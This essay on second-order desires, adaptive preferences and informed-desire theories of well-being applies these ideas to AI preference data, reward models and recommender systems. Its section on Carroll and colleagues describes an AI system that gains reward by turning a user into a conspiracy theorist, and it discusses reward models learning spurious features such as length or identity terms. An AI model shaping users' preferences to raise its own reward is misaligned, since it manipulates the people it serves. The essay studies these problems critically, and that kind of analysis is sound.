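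Frankfurt's physician is a problem for the simplest version of this view, since he wants to want the drug but doesn't value it. The natural repair is to exclude desires that someone wants to have only as a means to something else, such as treating patients better. Under this version, if the novelist wants to like criticism only because doing so would improve her book, she values the book and not the criticism.

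People can value something that is not a genuine value. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which is close to Railton's test of what a better-informed self would want. So a click could mislead because the novelist might not want to have the desire behind it, or because she might want to have it now but not under ideal conditions.

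Lewis also has to decide who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a recurring problem for such theories, which is what to say if people's dispositions don't converge. Smith, Lewis and Johnston, in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, disagree about how far reason can help. Smith analyses moral rightness by what an agent would desire if he deliberated by valid principles of reason, while Lewis thinks calling a disposition rational adds nothing. The problem is less pressing for a person's good, because two novelists could value different things under ideal conditions and each could be right about her own life.

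### Why should the higher desire speak for the person?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, accepts that people have desires about their desires, but he doubts that these second-order desires have any special authority, because they are still just desires. If the novelist is torn between wanting praise and wanting criticism, her wish to want criticism is one more competing desire, and being second-order doesn't make it more truly hers. She could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them won. And if a second-order desire needed a third-order one to give it authority, the third would need a fourth, and so on without end.

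Frankfurt foresaw the regress and thought that a person could end it without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. If a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no question about his higher-order desires remains. Watson replies that a decisive commitment is arbitrary if it is only a refusal to go any higher. If the commitment itself gives a desire its authority, the orders of desire do not explain that authority, and a person could just as well commit herself directly to a course of action.

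Frankfurt revised his account of what it is to identify with a desire more than once, as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In 1988 he compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could always add it up again but has a reason to stop if she has no conflicting results and expects none. In 1992 he added that identifying with a desire requires being satisfied with it, which means having no tendency to change one's condition. Peeters finds this too passive to fit Frankfurt's own view that a person takes an active part in shaping her will.

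The sum is the more useful comparison for judging what is good for someone. A wish that the novelist has reconsidered on different days and in different moods, with the same result each time, is better evidence than one she had once after a bad review. Satisfaction is much weaker evidence, because people who are exhausted or have given up can also lose any tendency to change. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the later Frankfurt held that identifying with a desire means accepting it, which doesn't require approving of it. On that view, someone could identify with a desire and still think it is bad for her.

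Watson instead separates wanting from valuing by their sources. In his view, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say define a good and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He thinks people usually first ask which course of action is most worth taking, and that their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. The novelist judges that her plot needs criticism, so she wants to want criticism. If Watson is right, her wish gets its authority from that judgment, and an assistant would learn more by asking why she has the wish than by recording that she has it.

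### Wishes born of shame

Some second-order desires are worse guides to a person's good than the desires they oppose. Watson points out that an attitude can come entirely from someone's upbringing and persist after she has stopped agreeing with it. A woman taught that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she sees no reason to stay married. Attitudes like hers are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in terms of right and wrong and feel guilty for acting against them.

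Another of Watson's examples is a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike someone who chooses celibacy after weighing what he would give up, this man doesn't think he would be giving up anything. Watson uses the case only to show that someone can desire what he doesn't value at all. But suppose the man asks an assistant to help him stop having these desires. If the assistant simply deferred to his second-order desire, it would be helping him fight an ordinary part of himself because of what he was taught to feel about it.

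Peeters describes a case from the philosopher David Velleman in which disowning a feeling harms the person. One of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, both loved and hated his father. Velleman argues that the patient became ill because he tried to dissociate himself from the hatred, not because his feelings were mixed. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a feeling from consciousness, whereas someone can reject a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, and remain fully aware of it. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it could be very hard for an assistant to tell whether a user was repressing a desire or rejecting it.

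The novelist might wish to want criticism because she has noticed that her chapters improve when she gets it. Or a teacher might have convinced her that enjoying praise was vain, even though more criticism would only make her abandon the book. She could describe the wish in the same words in both cases.

### Two people with the same clicks

Suppose that Daniel, a retired teacher who is writing a family history for his grandchildren, uses the same assistant as the novelist. Like her, he picks praise eight times out of ten. She would like to be rid of the habit, but he is happy with it because praise keeps him cheerful and he isn't trying to become a better writer.

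Imagine that even the prompts and responses in their records are the same, and that a developer fits a separate model to each of them. The fitting procedure is a function $F$ that turns a record $D$ into a set of scores, so

$$D_{\text{novelist}} = D_{\text{Daniel}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(D_{\text{novelist}}) = F(D_{\text{Daniel}}).$$

Both models score praise 1.39 higher than criticism. A more sophisticated method would not help if it used only the clicks. If the developer has found that 30% of people with such a record want to lose the habit, the estimated chance is 30% for both the novelist and Daniel. More clicks could raise or lower that figure, but it would stay the same for both as long as they kept choosing alike. In real life their chapters would differ, and the text could give a model some evidence, but that evidence would not come from their choices.

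A direct question would separate them quickly. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like to enjoy praise less than you do?", and that 80% of people who want to lose the habit say yes, compared with 10% of people who are content with it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who says yes wants to lose the habit is

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8 + 0.7\times 0.1} \approx 0.77,$$

and for someone who says no it is about 0.09. One honest answer does what any number of identical clicks could not. The percentages are invented, and the error rates would matter a great deal. Many people might say yes because it sounds more grown-up.

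Actions people take to bind themselves are harder to fake. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Her instruction is good evidence of which desires she wants to act on, at least on the day she gives it. Later she tells the assistant to ignore it and order fast food. Watson notes that a desire can affect a person's judgment, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while she wants it. If that has happened to Alice, the earlier instruction deserves more weight. But she may instead have recovered, or decided that the diet wasn't worth the misery. Asking her again the next morning would help to distinguish these possibilities.

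The settings people choose provide similar evidence. If the assistant let people switch off unrequested praise, the novelist might do so and Daniel wouldn't. A developer could also adapt Frankfurt's example of the willing addict, who would try to revive a fading desire. If a fault removed all praise for a month, Daniel would complain, and the novelist might be relieved. Later regret is also evidence, though someone can regret a choice because it turned out badly without wishing she had wanted something else.

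### Different questions, different preferences

Whether a comparison contains any of this information depends on the question the developer asked. Here is how the two writers might answer three questions about the same pair of comments.

| Question | Novelist | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Which set did you enjoy more? | Praise | Praise |
| Which set would you like to be someone who prefers? | Criticism | Praise |
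| Which set is the better piece of editing? | Criticism | Criticism |

The answers are, in order, a first-order liking, a second-order wish and a judgment of quality. A developer could store all three in the same format and fit the same kind of model to each. The novelist and Daniel differ only in their answers to the second question. If an interface uses the prompt "Which response do you prefer?", people have to decide for themselves which of the three questions they are answering.

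Mixing the answers to the two questions produces scores that measure neither desire. Suppose the novelist picks praise eight times out of ten on the first question and once out of ten on the second. Separate models would put praise ahead by 1.39 and behind by 2.20, reflecting a clear liking for praise and an even clearer wish to be without that liking. A model fitted to all 20 answers, nine for praise and eleven for criticism, would put praise behind by only 0.20, as if she hardly minded which she got.

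The form of the question matters as well as its content. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In one famous experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although both described the same odds. The paper concludes that asking people for their preferences helps to form those preferences. Asking people directly which desires they want to have could therefore also influence their answers. Daniel, for example, may never have thought about his taste for praise until the assistant asked whether he would like to lose it.

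### What recommender systems learn from clicks

Social media platforms have long relied on clicks, and their recommender systems rank the posts each user sees largely by predicting what will engage that user. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's ideas to these systems. In his view, part of living authentically is "volitional alignment", which means acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she really wants to paint.

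Brown quotes a simplified version of the formula that such systems use to rank posts, from a 2022 article by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

$$\begin{aligned}V ={}& P(\text{like}) + 3P(\text{comment}) + 10P(\text{share}) + 4(\text{expected dwell time})\\ &- 6P(\text{fake account}) - 7P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10P(\text{clickbait}).\end{aligned}$$

Dwell time is how long the user is likely to spend on the post. Suppose the novelist's feed could show her a post about a celebrity quarrel or an essay on plotting. She is 30% likely to like the quarrel post, 20% likely to comment on it and 10% likely to share it, and her expected dwell time is 0.5. For the essay, the figures are 20%, 5%, 5% and 0.4. Before any penalties, the quarrel post scores 3.9 and the essay 2.45, so she sees the quarrel post first. None of the positive terms depends on whether she wants to be someone who reads about celebrity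 quarrels.

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, whom Brown also quotes, describe recommenders as systems that "direct our attention to content we're likely to engage with". Clickbait is the obvious example of content that people engage with but aren't glad to have read. The penalty in the formula is meant to correct for this. If the system estimates a 20% chance that the post about the quarrel is clickbait, the post's score falls from 3.9 to 1.9, and the essay ranks above it. But the penalty depends on a property of the post, so it is the same for a reader who loves celebrity quarrels and has no regrets as for one who is trying to give them up.

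Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires because they rely on behavioural signals that carry too little information. He is more optimistic about self-understanding, which he counts as another part of authenticity, because recommendations can prompt people to question who they are. If the lawyer's feed kept filling with painting tutorials, she might wonder why. Without an explanation, she could draw the wrong conclusion, since the system may have picked the tutorials because people of her age in her city watch them. Brown therefore wants recommenders that explain their choices and that users can control.

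This argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often recommenders frustrate people. Controls would also be most useful to people who already know which desires they want to have and are willing to change a setting. In Brown's imagined case, the lawyer became frustrated only when a colleague asked whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer, so a control panel would not have helped her before then.

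AI researchers often call desires about desires "meta-preferences". In 2022 Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and colleagues argued that the study of AI's influence on people should consider meta-preferences, as well as people's preferences about how their preferences change, to distinguish permissible change from manipulation. The distinction matters because an AI system can make its predictions about a person come true by changing that person.

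### When the system changes the person

Most methods of training AI assume that what a person wants stays the same. To show what can go wrong, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}\rangle,$$

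where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions open to the AI. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person might be in, which covers her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. When she is in state $\theta$, she evaluates what happens by the reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the next cognitive state, so the AI's actions can change how she evaluates its later actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of behaving is best by all the reward functions that the person could come to have.

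The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob never wants to see them and values each exposure at −100. An exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to normal. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, and the system shows him conspiracy theories at ten steps in a row. The total is −1,000 by the original Bob's values, but 800 if each exposure is scored by the values Bob holds just before it.

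| Evaluation used | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 |
| Bob as he has become by the end | 1,000 |

A system that maximizes the middle figure will always convert Bob if it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to doing this, since they add up the engagement measured at each moment.

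Using only the initial evaluation seems safer, but in Bob's case it gives the right answer only if he starts out normal. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system following this rule would try to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They also imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

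The reward functions are not enough to decide which Bob to listen to, even if the original seems the obvious choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the story can be changed without changing the mathematics. For example, the AI could show a novelist harsh criticism instead of conspiracy theories. She hates it at first, comes to want more, and is glad of the change. The numbers could be exactly the same as in Bob's case, but most people would now side with the later self. The difference lies in how the change came about, or in the worth of what the person came to want, and the reward functions contain neither.

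Bob's second-order desires don't settle what is good for him either. At the start he would not want to become a conspiracy theorist, and afterwards he wants the system to keep showing him the material even if he loses his taste for it. He could be wholehearted both times and, in Frankfurt's sense, fully satisfied. In 1971 Frankfurt considered a similar case, in which another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concluded that both could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. That may be right about responsibility, but if someone else engineered the addiction, the addict's delight in it is poor evidence that it is good for him.

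Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which evaluations should count. Each one either encourages influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that in many situations it only allows the system to do nothing. Having the system plan only a few steps ahead doesn't solve the problem. Under weak conditions, planning far ahead always creates a reason to influence people, and planning a few steps ahead can create other reasons to do so. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful because people can help friends whose desires are changing without a theory of which desires have priority.

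### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose that developers try to get the change in preferences right. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. All of these change over a person's life, including through use of the systems meant to learn them. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem, like steering, in which the AI's actions affect both the world and the person's future evaluations. They argue that developers should ensure those evaluations change in a way that is coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation, empowering for the person and endorsed by them on reflection.

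The idea that some preferences should be deliberately shaped is not new. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire by habit, and public health campaigns against smoking. Their list of criteria also handles Bob's case better than any of the three totals does. He endorses his new preferences, but if he acquired them from false claims, they aren't grounded in knowledge. But having to judge whether preferences are grounded gives a great deal of power to whoever applies the list. A company that decides which beliefs count as grounded and steers its users' wants accordingly has more influence over them than one that merely serves their existing wants.

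One way to limit that power is to let an assistant deliberately change what someone wants only if she accepts the change beforehand and still endorses it afterwards. The novelist could ask for a little more criticism each week, with a review after three months. The rule would forbid Bob's conversion, since he would have refused it at the start. But Charlie might refuse too, and the rule would then forbid a therapy chatbot from trying to change the way he thinks, even if he would later have been grateful.

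## Does a preference need reasons behind it to count towards a person's good?

If Charlie turned down a therapy chatbot's help, a friend would probably ask him why. He might reply that his way of thinking protects him from disappointment, or he might have no answer except that he likes the way he is. The justification test likewise requires a reason beyond the preference itself.

### Two readings of the test

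Philosophers who say that a preference needs reasons behind it can mean two things. On the accepted-reasons reading, a preference meets this requirement if the person could give reasons for it that she herself accepts. On the independent-reasons reading, it meets the requirement only if there are good reasons for it, whether or not she accepts them.

There being a good reason for a preference is different from the person being able to give a reason for it. Suppose a novelist picks a critical set of comments on a hunch, and they happen to identify the hole in her plot. There is a good reason for her choice, but she couldn't have given it. Or suppose she turns criticism down because an astrologer told her that revising in March brings bad luck. She sincerely accepts that reason, but it is a bad one.

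The reasons a person accepts are easier to find out, because we can ask her. Relying on them also lets her judge her own life. But people can come up with a reason for almost anything. Requiring independent reasons rules out astrological ones, but then someone has to decide which reasons are good, and theories of well-being disagree about that.

Ordinary tastes can count towards a person's good on either reading. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla can say she enjoys it more, and enjoyment is a reason even if merely ranking chocolate higher isn't.

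### Wanting and seeming good

The test raises the old question of whether a thing is good for us because we want it, or whether we want it because it seems good. Desire theorists, as the philosopher Wendell O'Brien describes them, say it is good because we want it. If they are right, we shouldn't demand further reasons for a preference, at least when people want something for its own sake.

T. M. Scanlon and Joseph Raz both hold that a desire is normally a response to something the person sees in its object. That would explain why the man who turns on every radio he passes seems so odd, since he sees nothing in doing it. Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, defends a "buck-passing" account of goodness, on which calling a hammer good only reports that it has properties that give a person reasons to choose it. For a carpenter, these might be the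 right weight and balance, and a smooth handle that won't give her blisters. Scanlon proposes to understand "good for" through sets of reasons too. Raz, as Scanlon reports him, thinks that we have reason to do something only when there is some value in it, and he allows particular values, such as loyalty, to be reasons in their own right.

Another of Scanlon's examples comes closer to an AI assistant's position. A man who has no nails to pound himself is buying a present for a friend whose hobby is carpentry. He chooses a particular hammer because it has the properties his friend has reason to want. An assistant choosing comments for the novelist is in a similar position, and it will choose badly if it knows that she wants comments but not what she wants them for.

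The account also has to exclude reasons of the wrong kind. If a demon threatens to torture anyone who doesn't buy his firm's hammers, people have an excellent reason to buy them, but the threat doesn't make the hammers any better as hammers. Scanlon's solution is to count only reasons that come from the interests people have in hammers. Annotators can face a milder threat. If a company drops workers who disagree with the majority too often, an annotator has a good reason to pick the answer she expects to be popular, whether or not it would help the person who asked.

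Followers of David Hume reply that justification has to end somewhere, and that it ends in what people care about. Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason, and Hume thought he didn't need one. A Humean can agree that many desires depend on reasons, as Miriam's wish for a flu vaccine depends on her wish to avoid flu. But on this view, her basic concerns supply the reasons and don't need any of their own.

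In his best-known challenge to this view, Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people think he has a reason to avoid the agony, although he doesn't now care about it. A Humean can reply that he will care a great deal when Tuesday comes. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means that a person's good doesn't depend only on what she cares about now.

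This dispute is unsettled, but it matters less for preference data than one might expect. Even for Hume, justification ends in basic concerns, and the novelist's clicks are only distantly related to those. To find out whether praise is good for the novelist, a Humean would have to ask why she picks it, just as Scanlon would.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. On one telling, he has formed a false belief, which tasting the grapes would correct. On another, his tastes have changed, and grapes like these really are too sour for him now. The second version is harder for a desire theorist because the fox has made no mistake. He no longer wants the grapes, so he seems to lose nothing by going without them.

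Philosophers call his new preference adaptive because it has adjusted to what is available. Jon Elster, who made the fable famous among political theorists, objected that the fox's not wanting the grapes can't justify keeping them from him if he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster contrasted the fox, whose desires change without his choosing or noticing it, with Stoics and Buddhists, who set out to want less. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes Elster's charge as being that such preferences lack autonomy, and adds that few commentators would dismiss them altogether.

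Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with poverty and oppression. Sen worried that people who have long been deprived learn to ask for little, so a measure based on their desires makes their lives look better than they are. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, tells the story of Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She eventually left, and now helps other women report violence to the police. In a 2001 article of the same title, Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she relies instead on a list of central human capabilities.

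During her marriage, Vasanti could have given reasons for staying that she would have accepted, so her preference passes on the accepted-reasons reading. It fails on the independent-reasons reading if Nussbaum is right that being a woman is no reason to put up with violence.

A desire theorist has a good reply, though. Vasanti never wanted to be hit. She preferred a violent home to no home, and she would presumably have preferred a peaceful one to either, so her situation was already bad judged by her desires as a whole. Her view of what she was entitled to changed later, but she could have ranked the same options in the same order before and after, so a record of her rankings might not have shown the change.

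Richard Arneson's objection to desire theories doesn't depend on oppression. If satisfied desires are what make a life go well, he argues, people should cultivate desires that are easy to satisfy. As Heathwood notes, most desire theorists hold that a stronger desire does more good when it is satisfied and more harm when it is frustrated. If a desire has strength $s$ and a chance $p$ of satisfaction, its expected contribution is then

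$$ps-(1-p)s=s(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Suppose the novelist's desire to write a great book has a strength of 100 and a 30% chance of success. It contributes −40. A desire to fill one page a day, with a strength of 20 and a 95% chance of success, contributes 18. On this arithmetic she should take a pill that swaps one desire for the other, and everyone should give up any ambition that is more likely than not to fail.

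Desire theorists can answer that the aim is for people to get what they actually want, not to have as many satisfied desires as possible. The novelist wants to write a great book, so she has good reason to refuse the pill. This answer works before she takes the pill, but it helps less if someone has given it to her secretly, because by then she wants only to write her page a day and that desire is satisfied.

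Adaptation is not always bad. In *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), Rosati starts from the fact that nobody has the money or time to satisfy all her desires, and that some pursuits become impossible with age. Everyone has to give up some wants. Consider a man who loses his hearing and comes to prefer gardening to concerts. He knows why his tastes changed and is glad they did. He can also explain what he likes about gardening without mentioning concerts, whereas the fox's only objection to the grapes is that he can't reach them. The gardener's preference is adaptive, but it passes the justification test on both readings.

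Outsiders should also be slow to call such preferences irrational. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often saw attitudes like hers as rational, free and reflective of her identity. Staying may be the sensible choice if the alternatives are worse, though that doesn't make the marriage good for her. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues against erasing or replacing adaptive attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions such as autonomy. Many desire theorists appeal to such conditions, most often full information.

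Preferences can adapt to an AI assistant too. Suppose that when the novelist first used hers, its criticism was vague and useless, so she stopped wanting any and came to enjoy the praise. A later version criticises well, but she chooses praise as often as before.

### A verdict without its grounds

A standard comparison doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a preference model can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with being chosen, whether or not that feature justifies the choice.

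Suppose a simple model scores medical answers by two features, with $e=1$ if the answer cites good evidence and $l=1$ if it is long:

$$r = a\,e + b\,l.$$

In each of 100 comparisons, one answer is long and cites good evidence, and the other is short and cites none. Annotators choose the long answer 80 times. The gap between the two scores, $a+b$, is the credit for length plus the credit for evidence, and the best fit makes it $\ln 4\approx1.39$. The data don't determine how to divide that total between the two. When the model then compares a short answer with good evidence and a long one with none, it predicts that 80% of people will choose the short answer if evidence got all the credit, but only 20% if length did. The model could make the second prediction even if every annotator was choosing for the evidence.

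Confident tone causes the same problem when confident answers also tend to be correct. Developers can collect comparisons in which one feature appears without the other, but only for features they have already thought of.

Preference models' scores can depend on features few people would think of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source preference models to score answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 words and fragments for some models and 256,000 for others. The models overvalued tokens that occur more frequently, although a word's frequency is no reason to think it names something great.

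More disturbingly, one model gave its highest score to "freedom" but scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and close to stray fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think such scores probably come from training data in which identity groups appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses. If so, annotators may have rejected text for the good reason that it was hateful, while the model learned to penalize mentions of the group. These models don't usually score single words, but Christian and colleagues found similar biases with longer sequences.

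### Adding the grounds

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators to explain their choices. If those who chose the long medical answers wrote that they trusted the evidence, developers would know which feature of the answers to reward. *Positive Alignment* describes a version in which members of the public write rubrics for particular prompts, recording which response they prefer and why. Developers can then break a score down into criteria that people can check and argue about. The paper also lists limitations: the data come from relatively few places, language models that help to write the rubrics introduce their own biases, and conflicting preferences remain difficult to combine into one score.

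People's explanations of their preferences aren't always accurate. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for a reason. A written rationale shows at most that someone has a reason she accepts. That reason may not have caused her preference, and it may not be a good one.

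Developers can start with written principles as the grounds for choices, as in Constitutional AI, or work backwards from choices to principles. Inverse Constitutional AI takes a set of recorded choices and extracts the principles that best allow a language model to reconstruct them. One result might be "choose the longer answer", which would be a poor principle, but people can object to it once it is written down. The method selects principles for how well they reproduce the choices, so it doesn't show whether a principle is a good one.

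### Flourishing as a target

*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes training AI systems to support human flourishing. In contemporary research, flourishing covers health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships. The paper compares most existing alignment work to twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned a great deal about mental illness but could not tell from this alone what a good life was. An assistant could avoid every prohibited harm and still leave its users worse off in ways that are hard to measure. Training on preferences doesn't solve this problem, because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding.

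The paper also suggests that a positive aim might prevent faults such as sycophancy, instead of leaving developers to deal with them one at a time. It supports this mostly by analogy with people, whose psychiatric symptoms can improve when therapists work on their strengths. The analogy is a reason to try the idea on AI systems, but only weak evidence that it will work. Many of the proposed methods are general, such as adding more examples of wise and considerate conversation to the training data. Tests of whether a system supports flourishing are also at an early stage.

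The main objection is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. *Positive Alignment* warns against systems that steer people in ways they can't see, or that treat well-being as one quantity to maximize. It answers the objection by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes an assistant to help her act on her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition". People who would rather have an assistant that just follows instructions could choose one. The paper compares consented guidance to hiring a doctor or a lawyer, whose clients pay for expert judgment but make the final decision themselves.

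This works well for the novelist, who can ask for more criticism and change her mind later. The comparison with doctors is less reassuring at scale. A patient can get a second opinion from someone with different training, and one doctor's odd ideas about the good life affect a few thousand people at most. More than a billion people use AI systems every month, and many will never change a default setting, so whoever writes the default account of flourishing has great influence. The paper's proposal to spread oversight among many institutions and communities would reduce that influence, but a community can also be the source of a harmful preference.

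Consent is also least reliable for people whose preferences have adapted to bad circumstances. Suppose a woman in Vasanti's position asks an assistant to help her become more patient with her husband. She has authorized the guidance and it matches her goals, but it may make it easier for her to stay in danger. If the assistant refuses, or quietly steers her towards leaving, it replaces her judgment with that of its developers, who don't know what would happen to her if she left.

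The assistant could instead answer her question and also tell her that she doesn't have to put up with violence, what the law says, and where she could get help. She can disagree with any of this or point out something the assistant has overlooked, such as having nowhere to take her children. A system that only ranked its replies by a flourishing score might push her in the same direction, but it would give her nothing to disagree with.

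## Would the preferences of a better-informed self be a better guide?

The woman who wants to become more patient with a violent husband might want something else if she knew the law and had somewhere to take her children. Many philosophers hold that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the best-known version. Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon help him and ease his homesickness.

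Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in his reasoning about means. Lonnie-Plus's wants for himself are of little use to Lonnie. For example, Lonnie-Plus wants no more information because he already has it all. Railton therefore asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. The answer is clear fluids, so Railton's test counts those, and not milk, as good for Lonnie.

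Lonnie-Plus's wish is a desire about a desire, like the novelist's wish to want criticism, but Lonnie-Plus has all the facts and the novelist may not. If she has her wish only because a teacher disapproved of enjoying praise, a fully informed version of her would know whether more criticism would help, and might want her to keep liking praise.

Railton thinks a person's good, understood this way, explains things that happen. Tad is a traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, but he wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and people would naturally say Tad knew what was good for him. If Lonnie happened to drink some water and felt better, he might want it the next time. A preference model trained on his first choice would not capture what he learned, because he made that choice before he felt any effects.

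Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that their informed selves would want them to pursue cruel or philistine ends. He would rather criticise such ends as immoral or ugly than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.

### Brandt and Yudkowsky

Richard Brandt had proposed a different test in a 1979 book. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Nobody may sway her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments.

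Sennett objects that some of the worst desires would pass this test. An alcoholic may have lost his job, family and friends, know why, and still want to drink. Brandt knew that some desires learned early in life might resist any amount of reflection, and he was willing to call them rational. Railton's version handles the case better, because the informed alcoholic could still crave a drink but want his actual self to be free of the craving.

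The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed an objective for a future AI far more capable than people. According to a later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, understood themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people, with these improvements, would want the same things.

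An entry on the forum LessWrong illustrates the idea with a case close to Lonnie's. Fred doesn't know which box contains a diamond, and a friend who knows it is in box B infers that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky's proposal goes much further than correcting such mistakes. It also includes what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were", so their second-order desires count too.

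Coherent extrapolated volition keeps only what most people would agree on, so it is not a theory of one person's good. Improved versions of everyone might agree that writers should be free to choose their editors, but they are unlikely to all have a view about whether a particular novelist needs praise or criticism.

### Could anyone compare all the lives?

To say which life would be best for her, the novelist's informed self has to know what it would be like to live each possible life. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* as a choice between two ways of getting this knowledge.

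The informed self could live the lives one after another, but remembering the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many kisses can't find out what a kiss would be like for a person who had never kissed anybody. If the informed self instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would judge each one with only part of her experience, and her judgments might conflict with no obvious way to combine them.

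Rosati makes a similar point about character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's article, choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity does. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

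David Velleman and Don Loeb also doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to her. Gwern's main reply is that the argument works only if the informed self must never make a mistake. Two of the theses Gwern summarises relax that requirement. Stephen Campbell compares lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a person can assess a life without taking up the point of view of someone living it. Railton allows several options to tie for best.

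These replies are good enough for much of what people ask an assistant. We can find out whether the novelist should get more criticism this year without ranking every life she could lead. The objection is more serious for someone like Martha, the artist who could take a drug that would relieve her depression but make her less creative. She may have to become a different sort of person to appreciate what she would gain, and by then she may no longer appreciate what she has lost.

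### Advice from a stranger

Even if an informed self could compare the lives, her advice might seem to come from someone else. Loeb argues that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motivations should matter to that person's good. Rosati's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but the woman herself may lack it. She may then be no more moved by her informed self's advice than someone who hates chocolate would be by an imaginary self obsessed with it.

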